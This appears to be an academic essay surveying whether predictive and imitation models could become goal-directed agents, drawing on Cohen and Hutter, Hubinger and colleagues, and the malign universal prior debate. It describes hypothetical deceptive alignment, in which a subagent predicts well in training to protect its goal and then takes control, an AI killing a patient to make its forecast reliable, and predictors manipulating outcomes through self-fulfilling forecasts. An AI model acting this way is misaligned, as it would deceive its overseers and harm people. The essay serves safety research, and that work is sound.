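Cohen and Hutter consider a version of Branwen's scenario with a pure imitation learner. The learner infers that its recent outputs are part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI, continues the story as it predicts it would go, and so takes over the world. They note that Branwen considers his scenario plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

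They reply that an imitator's evidence normally doesn't support this. Humans on Earth wrote its training data, and that is also the best explanation of the data. The story would be a better explanation only if the prompt began one, or if someone arranged it deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, a program that gave a language model the goal of destroying humanity. Even then, the imitator would be predicting a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world and so couldn't write a superintelligent character that did it, even on a computer connected to the internet.

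HQU's growing belief that it is Clippy also depends on reward. Suppose a pure predictor gives Clippy a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a program samples text from its predictions. A few samples will sound like Clippy and raise the probability a lot, while the rest will lower it slightly. If the predictor updates the probability by Bayes' rule, the average change is zero, and in the long run about one text in 100,000 will be Clippy's. HQU's probability climbs because HQU chooses actions by their expected reward, so a huge imagined reward makes up for a tiny probability. The story is therefore better evidence about systems trained on reward than about predictors. One in 100,000 could still matter in practice, since a service with a million conversations a day would produce about ten Clippys in that time.

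Cohen and Hutter's point about human authors is also weaker for a model with tools. A novelist can write that a character broke into a bank's computers without knowing how. A model connected to a command line has to predict the commands themselves, and its training text includes commands from people who did know how. By simulating a skilled criminal, it could commit a real crime. That crime would still be far from taking over the world, and the model's best guide would be what humans have done.

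### Predicting what another AI would write

The general case for imitation assumes that humans produced the behaviour the network imitates. But AI systems now write some of the text on the internet. An accurate predictor of an AI's text will write what that AI would write, whatever the AI's goals are. Hubinger and colleagues single this out as a potentially fatal problem for predictive models, particularly because we might not know it was happening.

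"Conditioning Predictive Models" compares the way developers collect training data to a camera pointed at the world. To predict what the camera will show next, a model has to infer the hidden circumstances behind what it has shown so far. When we write a prompt, we ask what would follow if that text appeared in the data, which is called conditioning the model. The model can also infer earlier events from later ones. For instance, if someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that it was already there yesterday.

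Suppose we want new scientific results, so we prompt a model with the opening of a brilliant paper from the future. Assume that humans write 90% of papers at that time and AIs write 10%, but that an opening this good appears in one human paper in 10,000 and one AI paper in 100. The probability that an AI wrote it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.92$$

A model prompted for excellent research may predict that the author is probably an AI. If some AIs at the predicted time of writing are deceptive, the model's continuation may be what a deceptive AI would write. This can happen even if the predictor has no goal of its own, and the predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent to be untrustworthy. Hubinger and colleagues say we also shouldn't trust a human who was doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence.

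Their main remedy is to choose prompts that make a human author much more likely. This is difficult because we can condition only on what the camera would show, not directly on facts. The line "written by a human in 2019" makes a human author more likely, but an AI could have written it too. The same problem affects written reasoning, which we can trust only if we believe the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner.

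A prompt can also produce goal-directed text without any dangerous character. Suppose we write "The factory shipped its ten-thousandth computer in December, because in January the manager had decided to" and let the model continue. Say 90% of managers choose a cautious plan, which succeeds 10% of the time, and 10% choose a reckless plan, which succeeds 90% of the time. Given success, the two plans are equally likely, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The prompt raises the probability of the reckless plan from 10% to 50%. Someone who follows the model's suggestions would be choosing actions for their results, but the goal would come from the person who wrote the prompt.

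Despite these risks, Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They argue that accurate prediction is a simple objective, so it is easier to train a model that really pursues it.

### Agents inside a hypothesis

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the strangest of these arguments in 2016. It concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible program as an explanation of its data. A program of length ℓ bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and the probability of a sequence *x* is proportional to the total weight of the programs that output it:

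$$P(x) \propto \sum_{p\,:\,p \text{ outputs } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

This is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. It favours short programs and ignores how long they take to run. Christiano's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Data such as images from a camera on Earth take many bits to explain. A program has to specify how the universe works, where the camera is and how to read it.
2. Some very short programs run simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve and spread.
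3. Some of these beings realise that their behaviour affects the universal prior, and that other civilisations may use it to make important decisions.
4. They work out which parts of their universe a simple program would read as its output, and place there the data that such a civilisation would be trying to predict.
5. When their data match the observations, the predictor gives their program more weight. At an important moment, they change the output to influence the decision.

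One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns against its users must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu replies that the beings the program simulates decide on their own to turn against the users, so the program needs no extra code for it.

Xu also estimates how short such a program could be. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, takes about 4 bytes to specify in a suitable language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading the output, and rounds the total up to 16 bytes. By comparison, he thinks it takes at least a million bytes to describe the circumstances in which someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision.

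The beings have an advantage because they can ignore most universes. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits the beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If the beings concentrate on those cases, their program gains about 30 to 40 bits over one that treats all cases alike.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a program could have this advantage without any beings. They compare three explanations of a set of human actions:

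| Explanation | What the program has to specify |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | How Earth works, and where on Earth the data come from |
| Direct sampling | What makes a world important and exploitable, which such world Earth is, and where on Earth the data come from |
| Intelligent beings | Beings who choose to broadcast data from important and exploitable worlds, which such world Earth is, and where on Earth the data come from |

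The direct sampler and the beings need the same number of bits to pick out Earth and the place where the data come from. The two sides disagree about whether it takes fewer bits to define an important and exploitable world or to specify beings who will look for one. Cohen and Hutter think the definition is shorter, because intelligent beings wouldn't necessarily try a scheme that takes many resources and whose success they could never verify. They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should also believe that such beings have been feeding us everything we have ever observed.

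Christiano expects a program that defines the important worlds directly to take far more bits than one that describes a simple universe containing the beings. The direct program would have to describe the universal prior within the universal prior, whereas the beings could work out the definition for themselves. In an online exchange, Cohen replied that a universe needs similar overhead to produce beings who can do this.

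They also disagreed about whether the beings could find the output. Nothing inside a simulated universe shows which part of it the program reads. Cohen gave the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ possible rules, so picking out the right one takes about 127 bits. Christiano answered that the beings could target many rules at once and ignore the ones that would never produce anything interesting. He added that the ordinary explanation has the same problem, because whoever built the camera on Earth wasn't trying to match any output rule.

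We can use invented numbers to see how much depends on this. Suppose it takes 200 bits to define an important and exploitable world, and 128 bits to specify the beings' universe. The beings' program is then 72 bits shorter and gets 2⁷² times the weight. If we add 127 bits for guessing the output rule, their program is instead 55 bits longer and gets 1/2⁵⁵ of the weight. Nobody knows the real figures, and small changes in them can reverse the result.

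The essay *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* gives another reason for doubt. The beings have to understand the universal prior well enough to control its predictions, although they lack the computing power to use it themselves. One reply to the essay points out that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency.

Unlike this ideal predictor, a trained network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which isn't nearly enough to simulate a universe until life evolves. For the argument to apply, the network would have to reason about such beings abstractly and give weight to the possibility that they produce its training data. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself thinks only that the argument may be correct for the advanced systems people end up building.

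## Could a predictor's own reasoning be run by an agent?

A network that predicts a chess player's next move can follow only a few of the possible lines, so its accuracy depends on which ones it follows. Perhaps one part of the network chooses them by working out which computation would help most. Like an agent, that part would select its outputs for their expected effect, although they would go to the rest of the network rather than to the outside world. This subagent would be part of how the predictor works, not a copy of a planner in the data, so the replies about simulated planners don't rule it out.

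### Does deciding what to compute require a goal?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, argues that even a system that only answers questions needs goals. He was responding to people who wanted to build such a system, a superintelligent "Oracle", and thought it would need none. He writes that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what information to gather, how to condense it and which of the possible responses to give. People overlook this because their own goals are often in the background. Someone who tells a stranger that it is 7:30 doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, but they wanted to answer, and they looked at a watch they had bought for such occasions.

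Very few of the possible states of a computer's memory contain a good answer to a hard question, so finding one takes a strong optimisation process. Yudkowsky considers such a process frightening if it is much more powerful than we are and doesn't share our values, even if it only "wants to answer questions". He claims that building a safe Oracle is hard, not that building an Oracle is impossible.

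The argument shows that something must select good computations, but the selection can happen during training. For example, Leela's chess network has attention heads that follow the paths of rooks and bishops. Gradient descent found weights that make these heads bring in useful information, so nothing in the network has to compare possible attention patterns during a game. This is like the stored rule "at A, go to C", except that it specifies what to compute. Yudkowsky's Oracle also improves its own code, which a trained predictor doesn't do.

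A stored rule may fail on unfamiliar problems, so a very capable predictor might do better if it chose its computations as it worked. Training can produce something like this. The Thinker agent learned to choose which steps to imagine in Sokoban, although it learned from rewards.

Cohen and Hutter turn Yudkowsky's point into an argument about imitation learners:

1. An imitation learner predicts what a human would do.
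2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. These decisions serve a goal, which is to make the prediction accurate.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity, if possible, and use all available resources.
5. The part that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

### Prediction and planning in the tool AI debate

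In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could build advanced AI as a "tool" that works out answers and shows them to a user, instead of an agent that acts on them. In an online discussion of the idea, one participant argued that even the goal of answering correctly could lead an AI to escape its confinement. In the participant's example, an AI is asked about a patient's health and can give an answer that is 90% reliable. If it were able to escape, it would do so and kill the patient, because that would make its answer 100% reliable.

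Another participant replied that this confuses prediction with planning. A predictive system computes what is likely, given what it knows. A planning system also has variables that it is free to set, and it sets them to whatever scores best:

$$\text{prediction: } P(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{planning: } a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_y P(y \mid x, a)\, U(y)$$

Here *x* is the available information, *y* an outcome, *a* a possible action and *U* a utility function, which scores each outcome. In the patient's case, the predictive system only outputs its 90% figure. Its calculation contains no *a*, so it doesn't evaluate killing the patient as an option. The participant added that a system without a planning module doesn't magically acquire one.

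The person who had raised the example asked whether the system's model of the world would include its own answers and people's reactions to them. If so, they argued, the system would manipulate people whenever doing so gave better expected results. Someone replied that a predictive system could forecast all this and still have no reason to rank futures by anything except how likely they are. Someone else thought that modelling people's reactions to its answers would waste computing power the system needed for the question.

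The participants also discussed a system that has to forecast the effects of a report it hasn't written yet. It might try different reports until it found one that would still be true after people read it. One participant saw the beginnings of a preference in this search, because it would discard some futures and keep others. Next-token training doesn't include this kind of search.

The distinction between prediction and planning is sound for the system's final answer, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's point. A system with limited time could plan its own computations and still report only probabilities. In that plan, *a* would be a choice of what to compute and *U* the accuracy of the resulting prediction. The danger would depend on which effects of *a* the system's model includes.

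### What would the subagent know about its own effects?

Cohen and Hutter first object to the word "most" in the fourth step of the argument. Control over humanity is useful mainly for long-term goals, and an accurate prediction is a short-term one. Their main reply compares two models that the subagent might have of the effects of its choices:

| | Model N | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| What a choice changes | A variable in the network's computation | The state of a particular computer on Earth |
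| What the model says will follow | The rest of the computation, up to the prediction | The same, plus any effects on the world outside |
| Does it fit everything the subagent has observed? | Yes | Yes |

With either model, the subagent also needs knowledge of Earth, because it directs the prediction of people who live there. Only Model M connects its choices to Earth. The reply then goes like this:

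1. An agent needs beliefs about what its actions lead to.
2. If two models explain past experience equally well and one is much simpler, the agent is unlikely to take the more complex one seriously.
3. Every effect the subagent has ever observed happened inside the computation, so Model N explains them all.
4. Model N is much simpler than Model M.
5. The subagent will therefore not treat its choices as affecting the outside world, and will have no reason to try to control it.

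*Dreams of Friendliness* contains a possible objection to the third step. A running computer always affects its surroundings. A spinning hard drive, for example, exerts a tiny gravitational pull on things outside the room, and chaotic processes can magnify its effects. But this would be evidence against Model N only if the effect came back and changed the computation before the network finished its prediction. Cohen and Hutter point out that engineers work hard to prevent such side channels, so the channels are very unlikely to appear by accident. A subagent could look for one deliberately, but it would need a reason to think that its choices reach the outside world, and it would have no such reason until they had done so at least once.

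The claim about simplicity is harder to assess. Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs more than the subagent's existing model of Earth, even though Earth includes the computer, because that model covers only the choices the subagent really makes. Suppose the network is about to examine a queen sacrifice, and the subagent has to predict what would happen if it examined a knight move instead. To do this with Model M, it has to change the state of one computer in its model of Earth and work out the consequences. The laws of physics don't specify which state to change for which choice, so Model M needs a further rule that does.

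This shows that Model M needs an extra rule, but not that the rule is long. If the rule takes 40 bits, Model M gets 2⁻⁴⁰ times the weight of Model N, or about one part in a trillion. The subagent's past experience fits both models equally well, so it doesn't change this ratio. Loss can't fall below zero, so if the expected loss on a prediction is 3 nats, even perfect control of the world could reduce it by only 3 nats. Given Model M's low weight, the subagent could therefore expect to gain at most about 3 × 10⁻¹² nats by acting on it, and even a slight distraction from the prediction would increase the loss by more than that. If the rule takes only 10 bits, the maximum expected gain is about 0.003 nats, which might justify some effort.

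Model N must also include a description of how the network's computation works, which is easy to overlook when comparing the two models. If the subagent's model of Earth were detailed enough to include that computation, Model M could reuse it and might even be shorter than Model N. A network that learned about Earth from text is unlikely to model its own activations in such detail, so Cohen and Hutter are probably right about such networks. Their argument is weaker for a system that has learned a great deal about itself.

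The point about short-term goals doesn't depend on counting bits. Nobody can take over the world in the fraction of a second that a forward pass lasts. A subagent that cares only about the current prediction would therefore gain nothing by trying, even if it were certain of Model M. To be dangerous, it would also have to care about later predictions.

Hubinger and colleagues assume in most of "Conditioning Predictive Models" that a predictor doesn't care about later predictions, and so would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve them. When they examine this assumption, they are less confident than Cohen and Hutter. A model that manages its own thinking efficiently might start to count the rest of the world among its "internal cognitive resources". The model avoids this only if it draws the right boundary between itself and the world. They think it would be very hard to tell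 from a model's behaviour whether it has done so, but they hope that the right boundary is the more natural one to learn, or that researchers will be able to check it by looking inside the model.

They also describe a danger that doesn't require the subagent to have a model of Earth. To solve a hard problem, a predictor might search through possible algorithms and run one that turns out to have harmful goals. An agent with good goals would try to avoid this, but a predictor has no goal that would lead it to do so. They suggest having the model do its harder reasoning in writing, so that no single forward pass is powerful enough to search through algorithms. In the star-graph experiments, large language models managed only a handful of planning steps in one forward pass, which suggests that searching through algorithms in a single pass is still well beyond them, at least on that kind of problem.

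### Is learned inference a mesa-optimiser?

Predictors learn from their input while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. In a 2025 online exchange, one participant said that pretraining already finds a mesa-optimiser, meaning the part of the model that does this learning. They compared it to Solomonoff induction, the method of the ideal predictor in Christiano's argument, but said it has a better starting bias.

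Another participant hesitated to use the word "mesa-optimiser". They granted that good reasoning involves agency in principle, especially when time is short, which is close to Yudkowsky's point. But they distinguished a mesa-optimiser from "mere mesa-induction", a learned procedure that only draws inferences. They didn't think evidence of language models planning ahead was enough to show mesa-optimisation, since a model can plan ahead purely to find out what is likely. The first participant accepted "mesa-induction", saying that induction is a restricted kind of optimisation and that they hadn't meant to imply agency. So the two agreed about most of what pretraining produces but differed over what to call it.

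von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, examined this kind of learning in small networks. They trained transformers to predict sequences of vectors, generated in the simplest case by a linear rule that takes each vector to the next. The rule has to be worked out from the sequence itself. The researchers proposed that the network fits a small model to the sequence so far, by gradient descent on this objective:

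$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi\, s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

Here *s* is an observation and Φ is the inner model's estimate of the rule. The objective is the sum of the squared errors that Φ would have made on the steps already seen.

For example, in the sequence 8, 4, 2, each number is half the one before, so the right value of Φ is 0.5 and the next number is 1. If Φ starts at 0, the gradient is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40. With a step size of 0.01, one step of gradient descent moves Φ to 0.4, and the prediction is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A second step moves Φ to 0.48 and the prediction to 0.96.

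An attention layer can take the first of these steps without storing Φ. It multiplies the current number, 2, by each earlier number and uses the product to weight the number that followed it. With the same step size, this gives 0.01 × (16 × 4 + 8 × 2) = 0.8, the same prediction as before.

von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer could do this, then checked whether training produces it. In a one-layer network, it did so almost exactly, and the trained weights had the predicted pattern. A six-layer version performed almost exactly like six steps of a more elaborate optimiser, and the researchers could describe each attention head in it with 16 numbers instead of 3,200.

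For standard transformers the evidence is less direct. Their first layer learned to join consecutive observations, which gives later layers the pairs they need. Probes could read the coming observation more accurately from deeper layers, as we'd expect if each layer improved the estimate. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer network also fell in nearly the same way as that of a seven-step optimiser, though another method with the same errors would pass this test too. The researchers also designed a layer that minimises the objective (with a small penalty on large values of Φ) in a single step. A two-layer network containing it outperformed the deeper standard ones.

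The inner objective is accuracy on the part of the sequence that the network has already seen, and the process adjusts Φ to improve it. Von Oswald and colleagues call this process a mesa-optimiser because it optimises an internal objective. But that objective doesn't depend on what the network's prediction will lead to, so these networks aren't agents in the sense used here. The networks are small and the data artificial, so the study can't show that large language models learn in the same way.

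The inner objective can also be the wrong one for a new task. When the trained networks were given a list of inputs and answers, they learned to answer better as the list grew. But they had learned to use every observation to predict the next one, so they also used each answer to predict the next input, even though the two were unrelated. This mistake made them less accurate than they could have been, but it gave them no goal beyond prediction.

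### Predicting well in order to keep a goal

A more worrying subagent would be deceptively aligned, with a goal of its own that it protects by predicting well. Hubinger's 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. Training selects for reaching corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It has five attempts, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B first, training changes its objective to reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, training leaves its objective alone, and it can go to B on the other three.

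The paper gives three conditions for this. The network's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. The network must represent that training is selecting it and what training is selecting for. And it must predict that the threat of modification will eventually end. On AXRP, Hubinger also said that one reason to expect networks with internal objectives is that search is relatively simple and works well in new situations.

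The robot learns by reinforcement learning, and the paper claims only that deceptive alignment might happen. Hubinger has said that the argument applies to any kind of machine learning, so Cohen and Hutter construct a version for imitation learners:

1. A subagent in the network reads the input and controls the output, according to its own goal.
2. It believes that it is part of a program running on a computer on Earth, that training changes its weights to make human behaviour more probable, and that its outputs will affect the world after training.
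3. During training, it makes sure that the network imitates humans well, so that its own weights don't change.
4. After training, it uses the outputs to take control and pursue its goal.
5. The network predicts the training data as well as an honest imitator would, so the training loss can't distinguish between them.

For example, a network that predicts a purchasing manager's keystrokes might contain a subagent whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The subagent would predict the manager accurately until a program began executing the predicted keystrokes. It would then output keystrokes that order wire for making paperclips.

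### Would prediction teach a subagent about training?

Cohen and Hutter reply that a subagent has no reason to form the beliefs in the second step. Training favours a subagent only for what it adds to the current prediction, and nothing that happens after the network finishes computing affects that contribution. The subagent also never observes an update, because updates take place between computations.

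They also question whether it would come to see itself as a program on Earth. No fact about physics determines which part of the world an agent should regard as itself. Current planning algorithms work without representing themselves as part of the world. AlphaZero's search, for instance, computes the position each chess move leads to, but it doesn't represent the computer it runs on.

Knowledge about training can improve a model's predictions. In "Conditioning Predictive Models", Hubinger and colleagues suggest that situational awareness, a model's understanding of how it fits into the world, could help it predict machine learning papers, the actions of AI companies, text by other AIs, and how developers select training data. Jacob Pfau, commenting on their work, argued that this last benefit grows as developers clean their data more strictly. For example, if they remove duplicates, a model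 that recognises the start of a passage from earlier in its training could infer that the rest will probably be different.

Hubinger replied that situational awareness matters in pretraining, but less than in reinforcement learning, where a model acts in the world. He and his colleagues expect a predictor to develop it eventually, once it becomes the most efficient way to lower the loss further.

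This is a good reason to expect a strong predictor to represent facts about training, but representing those facts doesn't give it a goal to protect from training. A network can use the fact that developers removed duplicates like any other fact, without selecting its outputs to protect its weights. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a model could predict people who understand the model's situation without understanding it itself. They also count it in favour of predictors that next-token training doesn't directly reward caring about the future, which a deceptive agent has to do.

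### Would training wear the subagent away?

Cohen and Hutter argue that if a subagent with these beliefs did appear, it couldn't protect itself. Another part of the network, which they call the subimitator, has to work out what a human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to start the subimitator and approve its output. They compare it to a queen who has great power but must never use it. Training should replace the subagent with a constant "yes", or use its weights for something more helpful, such as spotting exceptions that the subimitator misses.

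Choosing its outputs carefully won't let the subagent stop training from changing it. If it doesn't approve the human-like prediction, training changes it for predicting badly. If it does approve, the update probably still isn't zero, because even a perfect predictor that gives a blunder a probability of 0.7 gets pushed toward the blunder when the player makes it and away from it when the player doesn't.

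But those pushes cancel out on average, which points to a weakness in the reply. Once the network predicts as well as it can, gradient descent doesn't push the weights that hold the subagent's goal in any consistent direction. The 2019 paper makes a similar point about "crystallisation". When a deceptive network's goal no longer affects its outputs in training, little changes the goal except random drift and any bias towards simpler or faster networks. Cohen and Hutter think their argument still applies after this happens, since the subagent's weights could be doing something more useful.

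Which of them is right depends partly on how much spare capacity the network has. If capacity is scarce, a subagent that contributes nothing takes up weights that could improve prediction, and training will probably repurpose them. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the loss gradient offsets the shrinkage. If each step removed 0.01% of a weight that does nothing for prediction, less than 1% of it would remain after 50,000 steps. A large network trained without weight decay could keep unused weights for much longer.

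A subagent might also share its weights with the subimitator. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a good predictor of humans needs machinery for long-term planning, because humans plan for the long term. It might be relatively easy for gradient descent to reuse this machinery for a goal of the network's own. In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, one commenter noted that such a network would contain an optimiser and control how it is used, which isn't quite the same as being an optimiser.

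Cohen and Hutter respond with the example of a network that identifies the subject of a picture and the artist of a piece of music. If training continues with pictures only, the network gets worse at music, even though the same weights do both jobs. But the network would still use its planning machinery to predict people, so only the parts that serve the subagent alone, such as its goal and its test for whether training is over, could decay. If those parts are small, they use few of the network's resources, and the pressure to remove them is weak. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument isn't conclusive, and that they trust it less than their other arguments because it depends on the network's architecture.

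### Is a deceptive predictor simpler than an honest one?

Gradient descent could also favour deception from the start. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a later argument by Hubinger, updates toward deceptive alignment can greatly improve performance, and deceptively aligned models are simpler than genuinely aligned ones. An aligned model has to store the training goal, or at least a way of finding it, in its weights, whereas a deceptive model can store a much shorter goal and use its knowledge of the world to infer what training requires. The summary describes these claims as somewhat speculative.

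Hubinger and colleagues think this argument is much weaker for predictors. Human preferences are complicated even for a model that knows everything else about the world, so a model trained to satisfy them has a lot to store. For a predictor, almost all the difficulty is in understanding the world, which a deceptive model also has to do. Once a model understands the world, the goal of giving accurate probabilities takes very little to specify, so an honest predictor may be about as simple as a deceptive one.

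An honest predictor has to specify what it is predicting, such as whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, and how to apply this in unfamiliar cases, such as when no humans are left to collect the data. A deceptive model could skip this and infer which answer would give it the most power, but it has to specify its own goal. For example, a model whose goal is paperclips must be able to tell how many there are in any possible state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues think that whether training produces the honest or the deceptive model probably depends on which specification is shorter, and recommend collecting training data in as simple a way as possible.

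In a later online exchange, a critic found this argument mostly unconvincing and asked why an exact description of how developers gathered web pages should be simpler than one of how they scored a reinforcement learning agent. The critic thought a predictor's lower situational awareness and lack of long-term incentives were better reasons for optimism.

Their estimates were nevertheless similar. Hubinger first gave about a 1% chance that pretraining, with at most light further training, would produce a coherent deceptively aligned agent, then raised it to about 5%. The critic also suggested perhaps 5%, but for a more extreme case, in which pretraining alone produces systems that can replace all human experts. If such a system wrote out little of its reasoning, it would have to do much of it in its activations, where people can't easily read it.

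## Could a predictor gain by steering the world it predicts?

In ordinary next-token training, a prediction can't change the text used to score it. But once people act on a predictor's forecasts, the forecasts can change what happens. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that "somehow brings about its own truth". If such forecasts score well, a predictor could become more accurate by changing the world instead of understanding it better. Whether training would teach it to do this depends on how the scores are produced.

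### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a website publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run next month. Depositors read the forecast, and a high figure leads them to withdraw their money. If the website publishes *f*, the true probability becomes

$$p(f) = \begin{cases} 0.05 & \text{if } f < 0.4 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.4 \le f \le 0.6 \\ 0.95 & \text{if } f > 0.6 \end{cases}$$

A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. A forecast of 0.2 is not, because publishing it makes the true probability 0.05. Three forecasts are self-consistent, and we can compute the expected loss of each:

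$$L = -p(f)\ln f - (1 - p(f))\ln(1 - f)$$

| Forecast | True probability | Expected loss (nats) | Runs per 1,000 such banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 950 |

All three forecasts are honest, but the extreme ones have a lower loss because they make the outcome more certain. The loss is the same for 0.05 and 0.95, although 0.95 leads to 900 more runs.

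Something similar happens with real forecasts. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of the Federal Reserve predicting a recession, which leads businesses to build fewer factories and so makes a recession more likely. He adds that it is often hard to tell whether a forecast will fulfil or defeat itself. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes a forecast that may have helped defeat itself. In the summer of 2014, forecasters projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention, and the projection helped prompt the international response that prevented this.

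A self-defeating forecast may have no self-consistent value, meaning one that is still correct after it is published. If any forecast above 0.5 makes the true probability 0.1, and any other makes it 0.9, every published forecast is wrong. An election can have more than one self-consistent forecast. *Real-Life Examples* quotes a paper arguing that a pollster can always find a prediction that will come true without changing the winner. But there may also be predictions that come true only because publishing them changes the winner.

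### Which forecasts does training favour?

Suppose developers test many predictors, each at its own large group of similar banks, and keep the one with the lowest loss after a year. They will keep one that publishes 0.05 or 0.95. The predictor doesn't need to model its influence on depositors, because the developers' selection alone favours forecasts that influence them.

Now suppose they train a predictor on records from before the website existed, in which 500 of 1,000 banks had runs. No forecast can change these records, so the loss is lowest at 0.5. After deployment, the predictor still publishes 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69, although either extreme would do better. If only 100 of the banks in the records had had runs, it would publish 0.1, and the true probability would fall to 0.05. The forecast would change the world, but training wouldn't have favoured it for having that effect.

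Developers could also continue training after deployment, using new outcomes as they arrive. A small change in the forecast then affects the expected loss in two ways:

$$\frac{dL}{df} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\,\frac{dp}{df}$$

The first term is the effect of changing the forecast while the probability of a run stays the same. The second is the effect of the forecast on that probability. Ordinary gradient descent follows only the first term, because it treats observed outcomes as fixed.

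The two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose depositors react more smoothly, so that *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*f*. The only self-consistent forecast is then 0.5. At a forecast of 0.6, the true probability is 0.58. The first term is about 0.08, so gradient descent lowers the forecast toward 0.5. But the second term is about −0.32, so a method that followed the whole derivative would raise the forecast. It would settle near 0.96, where the true probability is only 0.87. The loss there is 0.46, compared with 0.69 at the self-consistent forecast. Such a method would train the predictor to make exaggerated forecasts, because they make depositors more predictable.

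Ordinary updates can still lead to self-fulfilling forecasts by accident. One example from an online discussion has two possible outcomes, A and B. When the system predicts A, A follows 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always follows. The system chooses its prediction at random according to its current beliefs, ignoring its own influence. If it believes A has probability *q*, A happens with probability 0.99*q*. If developers retrain it after each large batch of predictions on only that batch's outcomes, *q* shrinks by 1% each time. Starting from near-certainty in A, the system gives A a probability of about 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. It ends up correctly predicting B almost every time, although no update rewarded it for influencing anything.

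### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine built to forecast anything as accurately as possible. The characters disagree about what it will do. A mathematician among them points out that training always makes the machine's outputs more like past observations, whereas a reinforcement learner would pursue reward more strategically.

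*Real-Life Examples* suggests that a predictor might make self-fulfilling forecasts and also push the world toward outcomes that are easy to predict. One character in the story imagines a boot stamping on a face forever because it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". A milder real example is the introduction of permanent surnames, which made people easier for states to identify and tax.

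Prediction markets can create the opposite incentive. Someone who can influence an event gains by betting on an unlikely outcome and then bringing it about. A poll of doubtful origin once showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, and the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before closing the day at 70. A political scientist suspected that the poll's creators partly wanted to move the market, but the pollster denied it.

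The story ends with a strategic cluster of connections inside the machine. Training keeps the cluster because the useful information it provides improves accuracy more than its manipulation of the outputs reduces it. Cohen and Hutter argue that training would gradually remove this kind of subagent.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. A predictor might model a machine that makes good forecasts without identifying that machine as itself. If the predictor tried to simulate the machine in full, the simulated machine would have to simulate itself, and so on. The predictor would either never finish or have to use a rough model.

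A commenter answered that training favours simple networks. A network that learned about itself would contain both its prediction machinery and a model of that machinery. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and the commenter thought the network would then identify the model with itself. John_Maxwell replied that a network doesn't automatically know how it works, just as having a brain doesn't make someone a neuroscientist.

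Another commenter found that much of their disagreement with him was about training. They had imagined a predictor whose forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known, and expected this to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. But they agreed that a predictor trained only on data it can't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't look for such forecasts.

Even with a fixed training set, a predictor might find a self-fulfilling forecast during inference. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* points out that the predictor only has to believe there is some forecaster whose predictions always seem to come true. Suppose we ask how a bank will do after its depositors consult such a forecaster. The predictor considers different forecasts and rejects those that would turn out wrong, which leaves only self-fulfilling ones. If someone publishes the predictor's answer, it may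 come true.

People can avoid some of these problems by asking questions whose answers don't depend on the forecast. Participants suggested asking what would happen in a world without AI forecasters, or if the user took a particular action immediately, before any new information could arrive.

### Would the best predictor be a consequentialist?

An online essay argued that predictors may become dangerous even if all their training data are fixed. According to the essay, the model that best predicts hard data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects and is therefore an agent in the sense used here. Very hard problems strongly favour general methods, and working backward from a desired outcome is more general than a collection of heuristics. Such a model wouldn't need to practise influencing its data during training, because if it were capable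 enough, it could work out how the first time it had the chance.

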